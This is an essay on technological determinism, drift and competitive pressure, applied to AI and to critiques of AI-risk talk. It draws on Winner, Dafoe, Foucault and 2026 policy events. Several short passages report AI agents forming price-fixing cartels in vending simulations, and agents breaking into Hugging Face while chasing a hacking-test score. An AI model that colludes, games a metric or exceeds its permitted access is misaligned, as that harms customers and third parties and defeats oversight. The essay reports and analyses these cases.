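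The basic transfer worked 184 times out of 197. Without error correction, a run of 100 transfers at that rate would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, and a machine that copies itself would presumably need far more than 100 transfers. Removing atoms is more reliable. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) removed silicon atoms in all 163 attempts with a molecule they had designed for the purpose, though their larger structures still involved only about ten atoms. Both teams include Ralph Merkle, whom Brown and Duguid had quoted on the carefully controlled environment that any artificial replicator would need.

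This result supports their complaint that forecasters jump from a technology's first few steps to its millionth. It gives little support to their claim that society shapes how technology develops, because difficult chemistry, rather than a protest movement, held nanotechnology back.

### Machines that form cartels

Brown and Duguid's claims about what machines can do are out of date. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's language, common sense or social skills. Language models now learn from examples and converse fluently.

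The reply also listed things that machines would have to do before artificial life could be more than a metaphor, such as survive a committee meeting, join a union or "engineer a cartel". The company Andon Labs tests AI agents by putting them in charge of simulated vending-machine businesses. Futurism reported that one of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6, formed a cartel with its competitors there and that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other simulations. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing might break American antitrust law but later proposed something similar. It also broke 11 truces.

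Cartels among real businesses may be harder to keep together. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies of collusion between AI agents use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. But in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face outside any simulation.

Joy's date of 2030 for intelligent machines looks far more plausible than it did in 2000, at least for machines without bodies. But he was wrong about replication. He regarded copying on computer networks as a nuisance that could at worst bring down a network, and reserved his fear for things that replicate in the physical world. So far, nobody has built a self-copying robot or nanomachine that could survive on its own, while anyone with suitable chips can copy and run a capable AI model.

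### The argument that is left

Brown and Duguid argued that the danger was remote, because machines were weak and large steps were still missing. They also argued that people respond to danger with laws, protests and new institutions. The second argument does not depend on the first, because a government can license or inspect a company's work whether its machines are weak or capable.

The failure of the first argument makes the second harder to rely on, because weak machines would have left society plenty of time to respond. Brown and Duguid's model was the burst of American institution-building in the early twentieth century, from antitrust law to the Red Cross, but by their own account it came after years of migration, squalor and corruption in the cities. They also assumed that only people can organise, noting that humans can act together against a virus but native seaweeds cannot act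 together against an invader. Agents that form cartels can also organise to some extent. An analyst therefore has to estimate how much a given social response would reduce a risk, rather than assume it will be enough.

A warning can defeat itself only if somebody gives it. If people concluded from the reply that society always copes, they would have no reason to act, and society might then fail to cope. Brown and Duguid understood this. They wrote in 2001 that society could not ignore such prophecies merely because earlier ones had turned out wrong, and that it had to act to prove Joy wrong. Their argument is a reason to ask people like Joy who could act on the danger and how, rather than to tell them to keep quiet.

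Failed prophecies are hard to use as evidence because a warning that worked can look the same as one that nobody needed. Brown and Duguid counted the Y2K bug, a fault in how older software stored dates, as a problem that planned action had headed off. Programmers spent years on repairs, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about how much of the work was necessary. Joy's warning about grey goo is easier to assess. No government gave up nanotechnology in response to his essay, so the fact that grey goo has not appeared can't be credited to his warning or to society's response.

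## How drift and competition can take control out of human hands

Brown and Duguid trusted people to respond to a dangerous technology with laws, protests and new institutions. That works only if people notice the danger in time and are in a position to act on it. Two political scientists, Langdon Winner and Allan Dafoe, have explained why these conditions often fail, and neither assumes that machines have goals of their own. Winner argues that people lose track of what they have set in motion. Dafoe argues that people may understand what they are doing but would lose ground to their rivals if they stopped.

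### Snowmobiles and drift

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner starts from the observation that nobody steers technology as a whole. Many groups each develop something for a narrow purpose, and the results interact to produce an outcome that nobody chose. He calls this technological drift, which, unlike determinism, has no fixed destination.

His fullest example of unchosen change comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher there began using a snowmobile for fishing trips. The herders saw that snowmobiles would let them do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept them close to their animals. The tame reindeer went wild, and after that only a party on snowmobiles could catch them. The herds shrank, possibly because the chase put too much strain on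 pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost money to buy and run, and many families had to sell their animals and leave herding. Without the herders choosing it, a highly egalitarian society had very quickly become divided into winners and losers.

Winner thinks people could have foreseen at least some of these effects. Somebody could have predicted the rising noise in cities, for example, and limited it before it harmed anyone's health. He argues that unintended consequences are "not not intended", meaning that planners seldom do anything to prevent them. He describes a voluntary determinism in which people expect a new technology to do more than its makers had in mind, are usually glad when it does, and put up with the bad surprises for the sake of the good ones.

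Drift is a problem for anyone who relies on society to react. American political theorists of Winner's time assumed that people who share an interest will organise to defend it. But people cannot organise against an effect they have not noticed, and by the time they notice it, they can often ask only for compensation. Winner calls this kind of politics "barndoor closure", after closing the barn door once the horses have left. The term describes the history of nuclear power fairly well, since much of the opposition followed accidents. It fits AI less well because people have warned about AI for at least a decade, so ignorance would not fully explain a failure to control it.

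Winner also quotes the Athenian poet and statesman Solon, who wrote some 2,600 years ago that nobody who begins a thing can tell how it will end. If that is true of all action, drift is not unique to technology. New machines differ only in degree, making drift worse by spreading effects faster and further.

### Means that need more means

A machine works only if people supply everything it needs, so a society that chooses the machine also commits itself to providing those things. Winner calls this the technological imperative. He points out that hearts became scarce only once surgeons could transplant them. For a larger example, he quotes the historian David Landes on the industrial revolution. Textile machines needed steam engines, the engines needed coal and iron, and moving the coal and iron required railways, which needed more of both.

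A technology binds people only as long as they want what it provides. A town that gave up cars could close its petrol stations. But people who depend on a system for light and food rarely treat it as optional, and Winner observes that anyone who objects to the next power station will seem malicious or mad. A similar dependence has grown around AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the share of the American stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40 percent. Many savers who never chose to bet on AI would therefore lose money if AI development slowed.

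People may also change what they want to suit the means they have, which Winner calls reverse adaptation. His example is the computer-scored entrance examination for American colleges, which could measure only what students could show by filling in squares with a pencil for four hours. Students and teachers adapted to the test, and by the 1970s people feared that school-leavers were getting worse at writing because teachers had little reason to teach what the test left out. Nobody had decided that writing was unimportant. Winner's evidence for this example is thin, resting largely on one testing official's remarks. The College Board, which runs the test, added a compulsory essay in 2005 but had dropped it for most students by 2021. So people can notice reverse adaptation and try to correct it, though it isn't easy.

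When OpenAI's software agents broke into Hugging Face, they behaved much like the students. According to Axios, they were trying to score higher on a test of their hacking ability. Winner was writing about people who let a score replace a purpose, and he did not foresee that people might build machines that would do the same.

### Orders that nobody could recall

Winner is most interested in large systems that even their commanders cannot direct. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise for a war on two fronts. Later that day he heard that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to call off the attack in the west. Moltke replied that it could not be done. According to the historian Barbara Tuchman, whom Winner cites, each of the army's 40 corps needed about 6,000 railway cars in 140 trains, and as many again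 for its supplies, all running to a timetable that had taken a year to prepare.

Tuchman also found evidence that the army could have stopped. Winner mentions this and says that it was no comfort to the Kaiser. But it matters more than he allows, because if Moltke was wrong, a general rather than the railways took the decision away from the Kaiser. Moltke did so by overstating what the railways required, much as the factory owners of 1844 overstated what their machines required. With better advice, the Kaiser might have regained the decision.

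Large systems also make it hard to say who is responsible for an act. After American soldiers massacred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, the defence of Lieutenant William Calley argued that he was merely a cog in the army's vast machine. His superiors replied that they were too far away to have known what was happening in the field. In 1977, Winner saw that this problem might extend to software. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had argued that a programmer might set up an evolving program without understanding its limits, and so would not deserve full responsibility or credit for what it did. Minsky seemed to be thinking of achievements such as playing draughts well, but Winner asked what would prevent such a program "from developing a lethal edge". People now have much the same worry about today's models, whose abilities often surprise the people who trained them.

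Winner's last example of lost control is *Frankenstein*, which he reads as a story about neglect. Victor flees because his own success horrifies him, and he makes no arrangements for the creature. The creature, who narrates or speaks roughly a third of the novel, argues its case well. It asks Victor to do his duty to it and promises to do its own in return. For a while Victor admits that he ought to make it happy before he complains of its wickedness. Winner thinks that two opposite beliefs blinded Victor. He was sure at first that his creation would be perfect and later that it was a disaster nobody could do anything about, and both beliefs let him avoid the work of looking after it.

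This is a better reading than the films offer, but care would not have solved all of Victor's problems. He destroys the second, female creature because she might refuse to honour an agreement he and the first creature made before she existed, and because the two creatures' descendants might endanger the human species. Winner calls this an act of violence by a man who believes he is being heroic. It is also one of the few times Victor thinks about the consequences before finishing the work.

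### Dafoe's chain

Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, offered his ideas as a complement to those of the constructivists, whom he accused thirteen years later of opening an empty box. One of his examples is a tomato-harvesting machine developed by University of California researchers. It cost more than $50,000 and saved growers five to seven dollars a ton. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although they produced more tomatoes, and some 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. Nobody had plotted this outcome, which Winner blames on a long-standing pattern in which public research served big farms.

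Competition is a simpler cause. A grower who picks by hand has to sell at the same price as one who harvests by machine and spends less per ton, and eventually gives up. Dafoe's theory of history, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, is based on this kind of pressure.

Dafoe, who went on to direct work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described the theory in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He had begun his doctorate at Cornell, in a department known for constructivist work, hoping to explain some very long trends. Archaeologists, for instance, generally find simpler societies the deeper they dig. He was told that this was technological determinism, a straw man that nobody serious defended.

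In Dafoe's explanation, any group is free to ignore a new capability when it appears, but one group adopts it and gains an advantage, perhaps by producing more cheaply or fighting better. Its neighbours feel the effects in their markets or on their borders, and they either adopt the capability too or lose resources to the group that has it. After enough rounds, nearly everyone uses it, including people who never liked it. Dafoe accepts the point, once made by opponents of determinism, that a technology merely opens a door, but he adds that military and economic competition "forces us through".

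Suppose two societies, A and B, have economies of equal size. A adopts a technology that B refuses, and the ratio of A's economy to B's then grows by 2 percent a year. After four years A's lead is about 8 percent, which good luck or a good ally could easily outweigh. But A's economy is twice as large as B's after 35 years, four times as large after 70, and about seven times as large after a century. If A always spends 3 percent of its income on its army, B has to spend 6 percent to match it in year 35 and 12 percent in year 70. B's leaders could therefore refuse the technology in any single year, but B could not keep refusing it forever.

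How quickly A outgrows B depends heavily on the size of its advantage. At 0.2 percent a year, A would need nearly 350 years to become twice as large as B, and at 20 percent it would need less than four. A society can therefore do without a slightly useful technology for a very long time before it falls far behind. Most of Europe has grown hardly any genetically modified crops and has lost little to rivals as a result.

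Dafoe's best example is Japan. For more than two centuries its rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, kept most foreigners out and restricted firearms. Dafoe says they gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns until the skill was lost. This is an overstatement, since farmers kept guns to scare animals off their crops, but Japanese weapons did fall far behind. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind. He demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to use if they wanted to surrender, and said he would return in a year with more ships. After some fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Japan had made a real choice, and its isolation by sea probably helped sustain that choice by making the country hard to invade, but it could not maintain it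 once a country with better ships intervened.

Governments usually adapt before anyone attacks, because they try to imagine a defeat and prevent it, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel rather than crash a series of aeroplanes. This makes the theory hard to test, as Dafoe acknowledges, because a government that arms itself out of fear of its neighbour looks much like one whose leaders simply admire weapons.

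### Near and far

Dafoe noticed that scholars who study technology up close nearly always reach constructivist conclusions, while those who study whole centuries lean towards determinism. He thinks each group is right about its own scale, and compares them to scientists studying waves. Some find that wind or a thrown stone makes ripples, while an eccentric reports that the water is always highest when the Moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss this report merely because they could not find the Moon's influence in any single ripple. Similarly, war is rare in the daily life that a sociologist observes but common over the centuries.

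The bicycle shows how the two views fit together. Racing cyclists and their quarrels over air tyres help explain its shape, but not why one country after another took up faster and cheaper transport. In Dafoe's account, the tastes of particular groups select technology at lower levels, while the strength of rival societies does so at higher levels.

This seems broadly right, though the comparison with tides makes it sound more predictive than it is. Dafoe cannot predict which technologies competition will select the way we can predict high tide, and it is easy to assume afterwards that whatever spread must have been useful. Some of his long trends also have other explanations. He cites Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but MacKenzie found that designers in the computer industry aimed at whatever rate of progress everyone expected. The two explanations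 are compatible, because fear of a competitor is a good reason to aim at the expected rate.

In the scenario called gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as AI takes over more of what they do. Writers on this scenario rely on much the same chain of reasoning.

### Rules and excuses

Constructivists can answer that people make the rules of competition. The factory owners of 1844 competed fiercely, but Parliament still limited the hours they could make children work. Because the limit applied to every owner, none lost much to a rival by obeying it.

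Dafoe would say that a rule binds only the people it can be enforced against. The shogun's restrictions applied to every gunsmith in Japan but not to American naval officers. But he concedes that military competition has declined a good deal and that the world now has more of a common culture, which should both leave more room for choice than the Tokugawa had.

The other answer is that "we have no choice" is often an excuse. Dafoe recognises this complaint and says that people now make it about AI, arguing that talking as if artificial general intelligence were inevitable deprives citizens of the power to imagine anything else. Dotson (2015) examines how people come to believe that some technologies are obligatory or unavoidable, and extends the analysis to "permissionless innovation", the doctrine that inventors should not need permission to try something. Dafoe replies that people who want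 to change history will waste their effort unless they have an accurate idea of what will resist them.

A company can sincerely fear its rivals and also welcome competition as an excuse not to change course. One way to find out which matters more is to propose a rule that would bind its rivals too. If competition is the main obstacle, the company should support the rule.

Axios describes the AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, and an example with invented numbers shows what each side has right. Two companies can each slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because the added danger cancels most of the gains. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0, so both race and get 1. This is the pressure Dafoe describes, and it is real. But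 if a government fines any company that races, and the fine costs it 2, racing brings in 2 when the other company slows down and minus 1 when it races. Slowing down still brings in 3 and 0, so both companies slow down.

The companies might also be less greedy, or more frightened. Suppose each values winning the race alone at 2 rather than 4. Each would then prefer to slow down if it could be sure the other was slowing down too, so inspectors they both trusted would be enough, without a fine.

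### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for such rules themselves in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to the text reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They did not ask for a pause, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace.

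This is Dafoe's chain as the people inside it describe it. Their account is some evidence, but people who work in a race have their own reasons to believe they cannot leave it. Yet at least one company had just paused its model training. Axios reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to do so. OpenAI also endorsed the employees' statement, but its own version, also quoted by thezvi, placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

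In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that Altman publicly agreed within the day, as did Elon Musk, who owns a rival company. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. On the face of it, companies would behave this way if competition really were the obstacle to slowing down.

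Their actual commitments were more modest. Amodei and Altman both promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Two frightened companies would need such inspectors, but inspectors alone do not slow anybody down. The next step would be for companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the pace of progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's warning that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. He was presumably thinking of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. If so, part of the pressure to race comes from a rule that legislators wrote and could amend. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's view that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities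 from the public.

The final step in Amodei's plan is an agreement with authoritarian governments. Until then, he wants to keep China from overtaking the United States and its allies, partly by restricting China's supply of advanced chips. His plan would therefore ease competition between companies but maintain it between states, where Dafoe's chain is hardest to break. In a second part of the essay, in November, Amodei asked for legislation that might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

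The employees had appealed to the government, but in early September the legislators who wrote three state laws on AI safety appealed to the companies. Their letter, posted on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), urged the companies to work together on setting a pace. These legislators had already passed laws, but the situation still resembles Winner's picture of a large system in which everybody can point to somebody else who ought to act.

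Yet the US government had acted quickly in June. On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Eight days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In October an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that OpenAI had also limited the initial release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and called the result a licensing system in practice. The forced withdrawal is the best evidence from 2026 for the constructivist side, because officials used existing powers to take two leading models off the market and competition did not stop them.

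The withdrawal is weaker evidence that a government could slow development, since withdrawing a model does not undo its training. The models were also back on 1 July, after nineteen days. That is too short for a rival to have forced their return, and officials may have relented for other reasons, though Dafoe might see another choice that could not last. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. If a rival that kept going gained 2 percent a year on the countries that slowed down, it would be about 4 percent further ahead after two years. At 20 percent a year, it would be 44 percent further ahead. Nobody has a good estimate of which rate is closer for AI.

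## How talk of runaway machines creates authority

Without a good estimate of how much would be lost by slowing down, officials have to decide whose guess to trust. Some critics of runaway-technology stories study decisions like this, asking how certain people become the experts on a danger and why governments treat it as urgent while neglecting others. Zachary's Technology and Society article opens with the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen on why this matters: technology may not drive history, but influential people believe it does, and their belief has consequences.

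These critics draw, directly or at second hand, on Michel Foucault, a French philosopher and historian who wrote about asylums, hospitals and prisons.

### Power and knowledge

Jensen and Richardson quote Foucault's claim that "power and knowledge directly imply one another". For example, doctors in an asylum have power over their patients, so they can watch them, compare them and keep records, and psychiatry develops from those records. Psychiatry then gives the doctors more power, because a court will accept their diagnosis as a reason to lock somebody up. Foucault's claim is narrower than the view readers sometimes attribute to him, that truth is whatever powerful people say it is.

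In the interview *Truth and Power*, Foucault uses "régime of truth" to mean the kinds of statement that a society accepts as true, its methods for telling true statements from false ones, and the standing of the people whose job is to say what counts as true. He admits that the link between power and knowledge is much easier to show for a "dubious" science such as psychiatry than for theoretical physics. AI research probably includes both kinds of knowledge. A forecast of what goals superintelligent machines will have is closer to early psychiatry, while a test of whether a model can break into a computer is closer to physics.

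In *The Discourse on Language*, Foucault (1971) describes the rules that limit who may speak about a subject and how. Some are prohibitions, since "not just anyone, finally, may speak of just anything". Others belong to academic disciplines. Biologists, for example, will consider whether a statement is true only if it concerns things they recognise and uses methods they accept. Gregor Mendel was right about heredity, but he treated the inherited trait as a new kind of object and followed it statistically through generations of plants. This made no sense to the biologists of his time, so he was not, in Foucault's phrase, "within the true". The botanist Matthias Schleiden was wrong to deny that plants reproduce sexually, but his colleagues could understand and correct his error.

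Foucault distinguishes between being right and being taken seriously, and his method deals with the second. It can help explain why officials listened to a warning about AI, or why they ignored one for decades, but it can't show whether the warning is correct.

Foucault also tells a story about a Japanese shogun who heard that Europeans owed their superiority to mathematics. The shogun kept an English sailor, Will Adams, at his palace, took private lessons from him and held on to power into old age. In the story, Japan had no mathematicians until the nineteenth century, though it actually had a flourishing mathematical tradition by the late 1600s. The story illustrates what Foucault calls a fellowship of discourse, a closed group whose members share knowledge only among themselves. An AI company comes close to this when only its own staff can examine its strongest models, because outsiders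 then have to take its word for the dangers and the safeguards.

### Who gets a hearing

An analyst who applied this to AI takeover might begin with the one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. It ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers divided the signatories into "AI scientists" and "other notable figures", which put expertise in building AI above every other kind. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe how Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning of extinction in a speech to the European Parliament that September. They also describe how, a year later, the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had signed the statement, to chair one of the groups working on its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

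The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also makes AI look like a matter for security officials and treaty negotiators. But someone who fears that an employer will use AI to cut wages needs help from a union or a labour lawyer.

Once people see the problem this way, some remedies seem more natural than others. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied certain rules to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, object that this threshold equates computing power with danger and pushes aside questions about labour, economics and how people use a model after its release. The threshold does leave those questions out, but officials also had a practical reason to like it, since a company can estimate the number of operations before it starts training.

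The vocabulary of AI may add to its makers' authority too. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, examine terms that have both a rich everyday meaning and a thin technical one. "Reasoning", in the technical sense, can mean that a model writes intermediate text before its answer. "Alignment" suggests moral harmony between people and machines, but in practice it often means training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A company can benefit from the impression the rich meaning creates and fall back on the thin one when somebody objects. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting" and stress that it works even when nobody intends to deceive.

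The critics are right that readers should ask which meaning of "agent" a speaker has in mind. But even agents in the thin sense can be alarming. OpenAI's software agents were agents only in that sense, and they still broke into Hugging Face, the company where Luccioni works.

People who warned of catastrophe gained a hearing, but they have had mixed success in shaping policy. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a safety bill that the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Oldenburg and Papyshev concede that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other route.

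### Magic and advertising

A second group of critics argues that talk of uncontrollable machines benefits the companies that make them. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, can produce extremely accurate results that nobody can fully explain. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) argue that people therefore describe these systems as both superhuman and mysterious, almost magical. They call this way of talking enchanted determinism, and argue that it shields the makers from blame, because nobody can hold them responsible for something seen as magic, while the systems go on sorting and classifying people.

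One of their cases is a study in which two Stanford researchers trained a program to guess from photographs whether people were gay. Given one photograph of each person, it picked the gay man out of a pair 81 percent of the time and the lesbian 71 percent of the time. The researchers suggested that hormones before birth had shaped the faces. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and two colleagues then surveyed 8,000 Americans about things like makeup, glasses and beards. For women, the answers to a few yes-or-no questions worked about as well as the program had, without any photograph. The program had mostly relied on how people present themselves, but its seemingly superhuman insight had hidden this.

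The case shows how mystery can inflate a claim, but it is weaker evidence that mystery frees anyone from responsibility. A drug company remains responsible for a drug even if no chemist knows how it works, and ignorance is an effective excuse only if courts and legislators accept it. Some admissions of ignorance are also sincere. AI companies cannot explain much of what their models do, and a company that pretended otherwise would be harder to hold to account.

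*Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) similarly argues that hype lets developers claim to have built something very powerful that they neither control nor are responsible for, and that supposed opponents repeat these grand claims without checking them. Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology stopped using the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in 2022 because it thought they misled the public.

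The historian Lee Vinsel made the best-known version of this charge in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on the hype it attacks, accepting a company's picture of enormous change but presenting the change as bad instead of good. One of his targets was the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, in which former employees of technology companies describe how thoroughly those companies can manipulate their users. The evidence for such powers was thin, though the claim would appeal to advertisers. Vinsel included academics in the charge, since they can build careers on the ethics of technologies that may never arrive. Nanotechnology is an example. Soon after Joy's essay about self-copying machines, the US government began paying university centres to study nanotechnology's social effects, most of which have yet to appear.

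Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains how such hype can last. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, but what he calls deep hype concerns a transformation of civilisation at some unspecified date, so nobody can ever show that it has failed, and investors stay interested. He adds that venture capitalists, who fund risky young companies in the hope of huge returns, can present their investments as an ethical duty if they also promise to protect humanity from extinction.

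This critique depends on the warnings exaggerating the technology's power. A warning that a chainsaw can take off a leg also implies that it cuts wood, but the warning is accurate, so nobody would call it hype. Vinsel wrote before ChatGPT, when scepticism about AI companies' promises was easier to defend. Belsunces Gonçalves treats artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any intellectual task a person can, as a fiction whose promises nobody can check. But people can check some of these promises, and AI agents that finish a day's software work have already fulfilled part of them. A critic now has to examine what a system can do before calling a particular warning about it an advertisement.

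A reputation for dangerous power can also be bad for business, as with the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models. This is a reason to doubt that talk of danger is simply advertising.

### Eighty-one papers

Bareis and colleagues wanted to know what academic writing on AI catastrophe takes for granted. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". They found 233 records, 45 of them duplicates. They read the remaining 188 abstracts and kept 110 papers, then dropped 29 while reading the papers themselves. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the final 81.

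They asked how the papers define AI, link it to existential risk, and treat time and probability, and which background conditions the papers discuss, such as money, materials and institutions.

Many of the papers describe AI as a rival to humans and measure its progress by contests such as chess, Go or a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam. A considerable share link the loss of control to machine consciousness, sentience or free will, often without explaining how a computer would acquire them. Bareis and colleagues are right to find this reasoning weak. Loss of control also wouldn't require any of these traits, since a system that pursued a goal effectively would be hard to stop even if it felt nothing.

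The reviewers found calculations of time and probability throughout the papers. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another proposes that society should accept at most a 5 percent risk from creating powerful AI. Bareis and colleagues think that such figures create an aura of objectivity and turn an author into an expert who can apparently calculate the future. This applies Foucault's point about authority to numerical estimates. Still, a number lets readers see exactly what they are disagreeing with, unlike a phrase such as "a serious possibility".

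Their most striking result is that almost none of the papers mention the background conditions that AI needs to improve, such as chips, electricity, investors and laws. Most of the papers take the improvement for granted. The exceptions include a paper by Leggett, who compares an out-of-control AI with the corporate market, a machine that people have already built and given the single goal of earning a return on capital.

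The review is good evidence about papers in the two databases but much weaker evidence about the whole field, because much of the work on AI risk appears in laboratory reports, preprints and online forums, which the search could not find. In August 2024, for example, the research group Epoch AI published a long report on whether the supply of electricity, chips and data would allow training runs to keep growing until 2030, the kind of question that the reviewers found missing. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that databases do not cover every scientific view, and they suspect that critics publish elsewhere. Many of the people they criticise also publish elsewhere. The search was also too early to catch most of the research on AI agents that act on their own. The reviewers mostly report their findings in words such as "many" and "almost no", so a reader cannot tell how common each fault was.

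They also overreach when they describe who has power. They write that ties between Vice President JD Vance and investors including Marc Andreessen helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen despises that agenda, and in his manifesto he treats people who want to slow AI down as enemies.

The evidence therefore supports calling much of the journal literature incomplete. Bareis and colleagues go further and conclude that these futures are "wishful worries", the historian David Brock's phrase for problems that it would be nice to have. That does not follow, because a paper can leave out the electricity supply and still describe something that could happen. Somebody would have to include the electricity supply in the analysis to find out.

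### The critics as a party to the dispute

Oldenburg and Papyshev avoid one fault of this literature, analysing only the people one disagrees with. They compare three sociotechnical imaginaries, a term the STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff defines as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", though scholars also use it for feared futures. They chose one text that reads like a manifesto for each imaginary. A text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established group that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, represents existential risk. A text by Andreessen represents acceleration, and one by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works with communities that AI may harm, represents concern with present harms.

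| | Existential risk (MIRI) | Acceleration (Andreessen) | Present harms (DAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Extinction, unless governments halt or strictly control development | Abundance through endless growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities, who may also refuse it |
| Social order and values | Survival comes first; today's laboratories are not serious enough | Builders and markets lead; regulators get in the way | Communities share decisions and researchers pay them for their work |
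| Science and technology | AI may take over discovery itself | Technology can solve any material problem | Research is political and should follow people's needs |
| Room for human choice | A short time in which to build a global "off switch" | Free markets or stagnation | Grassroots action or deeper inequality |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three are deterministic, including the critics. DAIR explicitly rejects technological determinism, but it expects AI to reproduce existing inequalities unless people radically change how research works. The critics are also part of the contest for authority. DAIR's story gives authority to community organisers and the researchers who work with them, rather than to the technical experts and world leaders favoured in MIRI's.

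The charge of determinism is too broad, however. A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without treatment is not a determinist about infections. MIRI and DAIR both say what will happen unless people act, and both call for action. They share a belief that half-measures will fail, and whether that belief is right depends on the problem. The comparison also rests on only three documents and is presented as only a snapshot.

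Oldenburg and Papyshev want regulators to collect evidence of harm, try out rules on a small scale and revise them, as nuclear regulators did after accidents. They acknowledge the objection that an AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to revise the rules. They reply that most AI failures so far have been small and visible, but leave open whether this will continue.

Critics can also make large factual claims without much support. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) argues that calling AI systems agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities responsible for them. This political point is reasonable, but he supports it by asserting that AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense, cannot lie or con, and are undoubtedly all domain-specific tools. The last claim is hard to reconcile with models that write software, hold conversations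 and run simulated businesses. Whether a model that proposes a secret cartel is "conning" anyone depends on the definition, but customers could pay higher prices either way. Rehak's political point does not need these claims, because a company can be responsible for a system whether or not the system has agency, much as an owner is responsible for a dog.

### Does catastrophe distract people?

The most common complaint about the harm done by talk of extinction is that it draws attention away from what AI is already doing. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made this case carefully in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They objected to making extinction a global priority, though they did not think it was impossible or that research on it should stop. Governments pass only so many laws in a year and researchers have limited time, so surveillance, disinformation and the effects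 of AI on workers would get less attention. They also pointed out that some remedies conflict. A rule against publishing AI models might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

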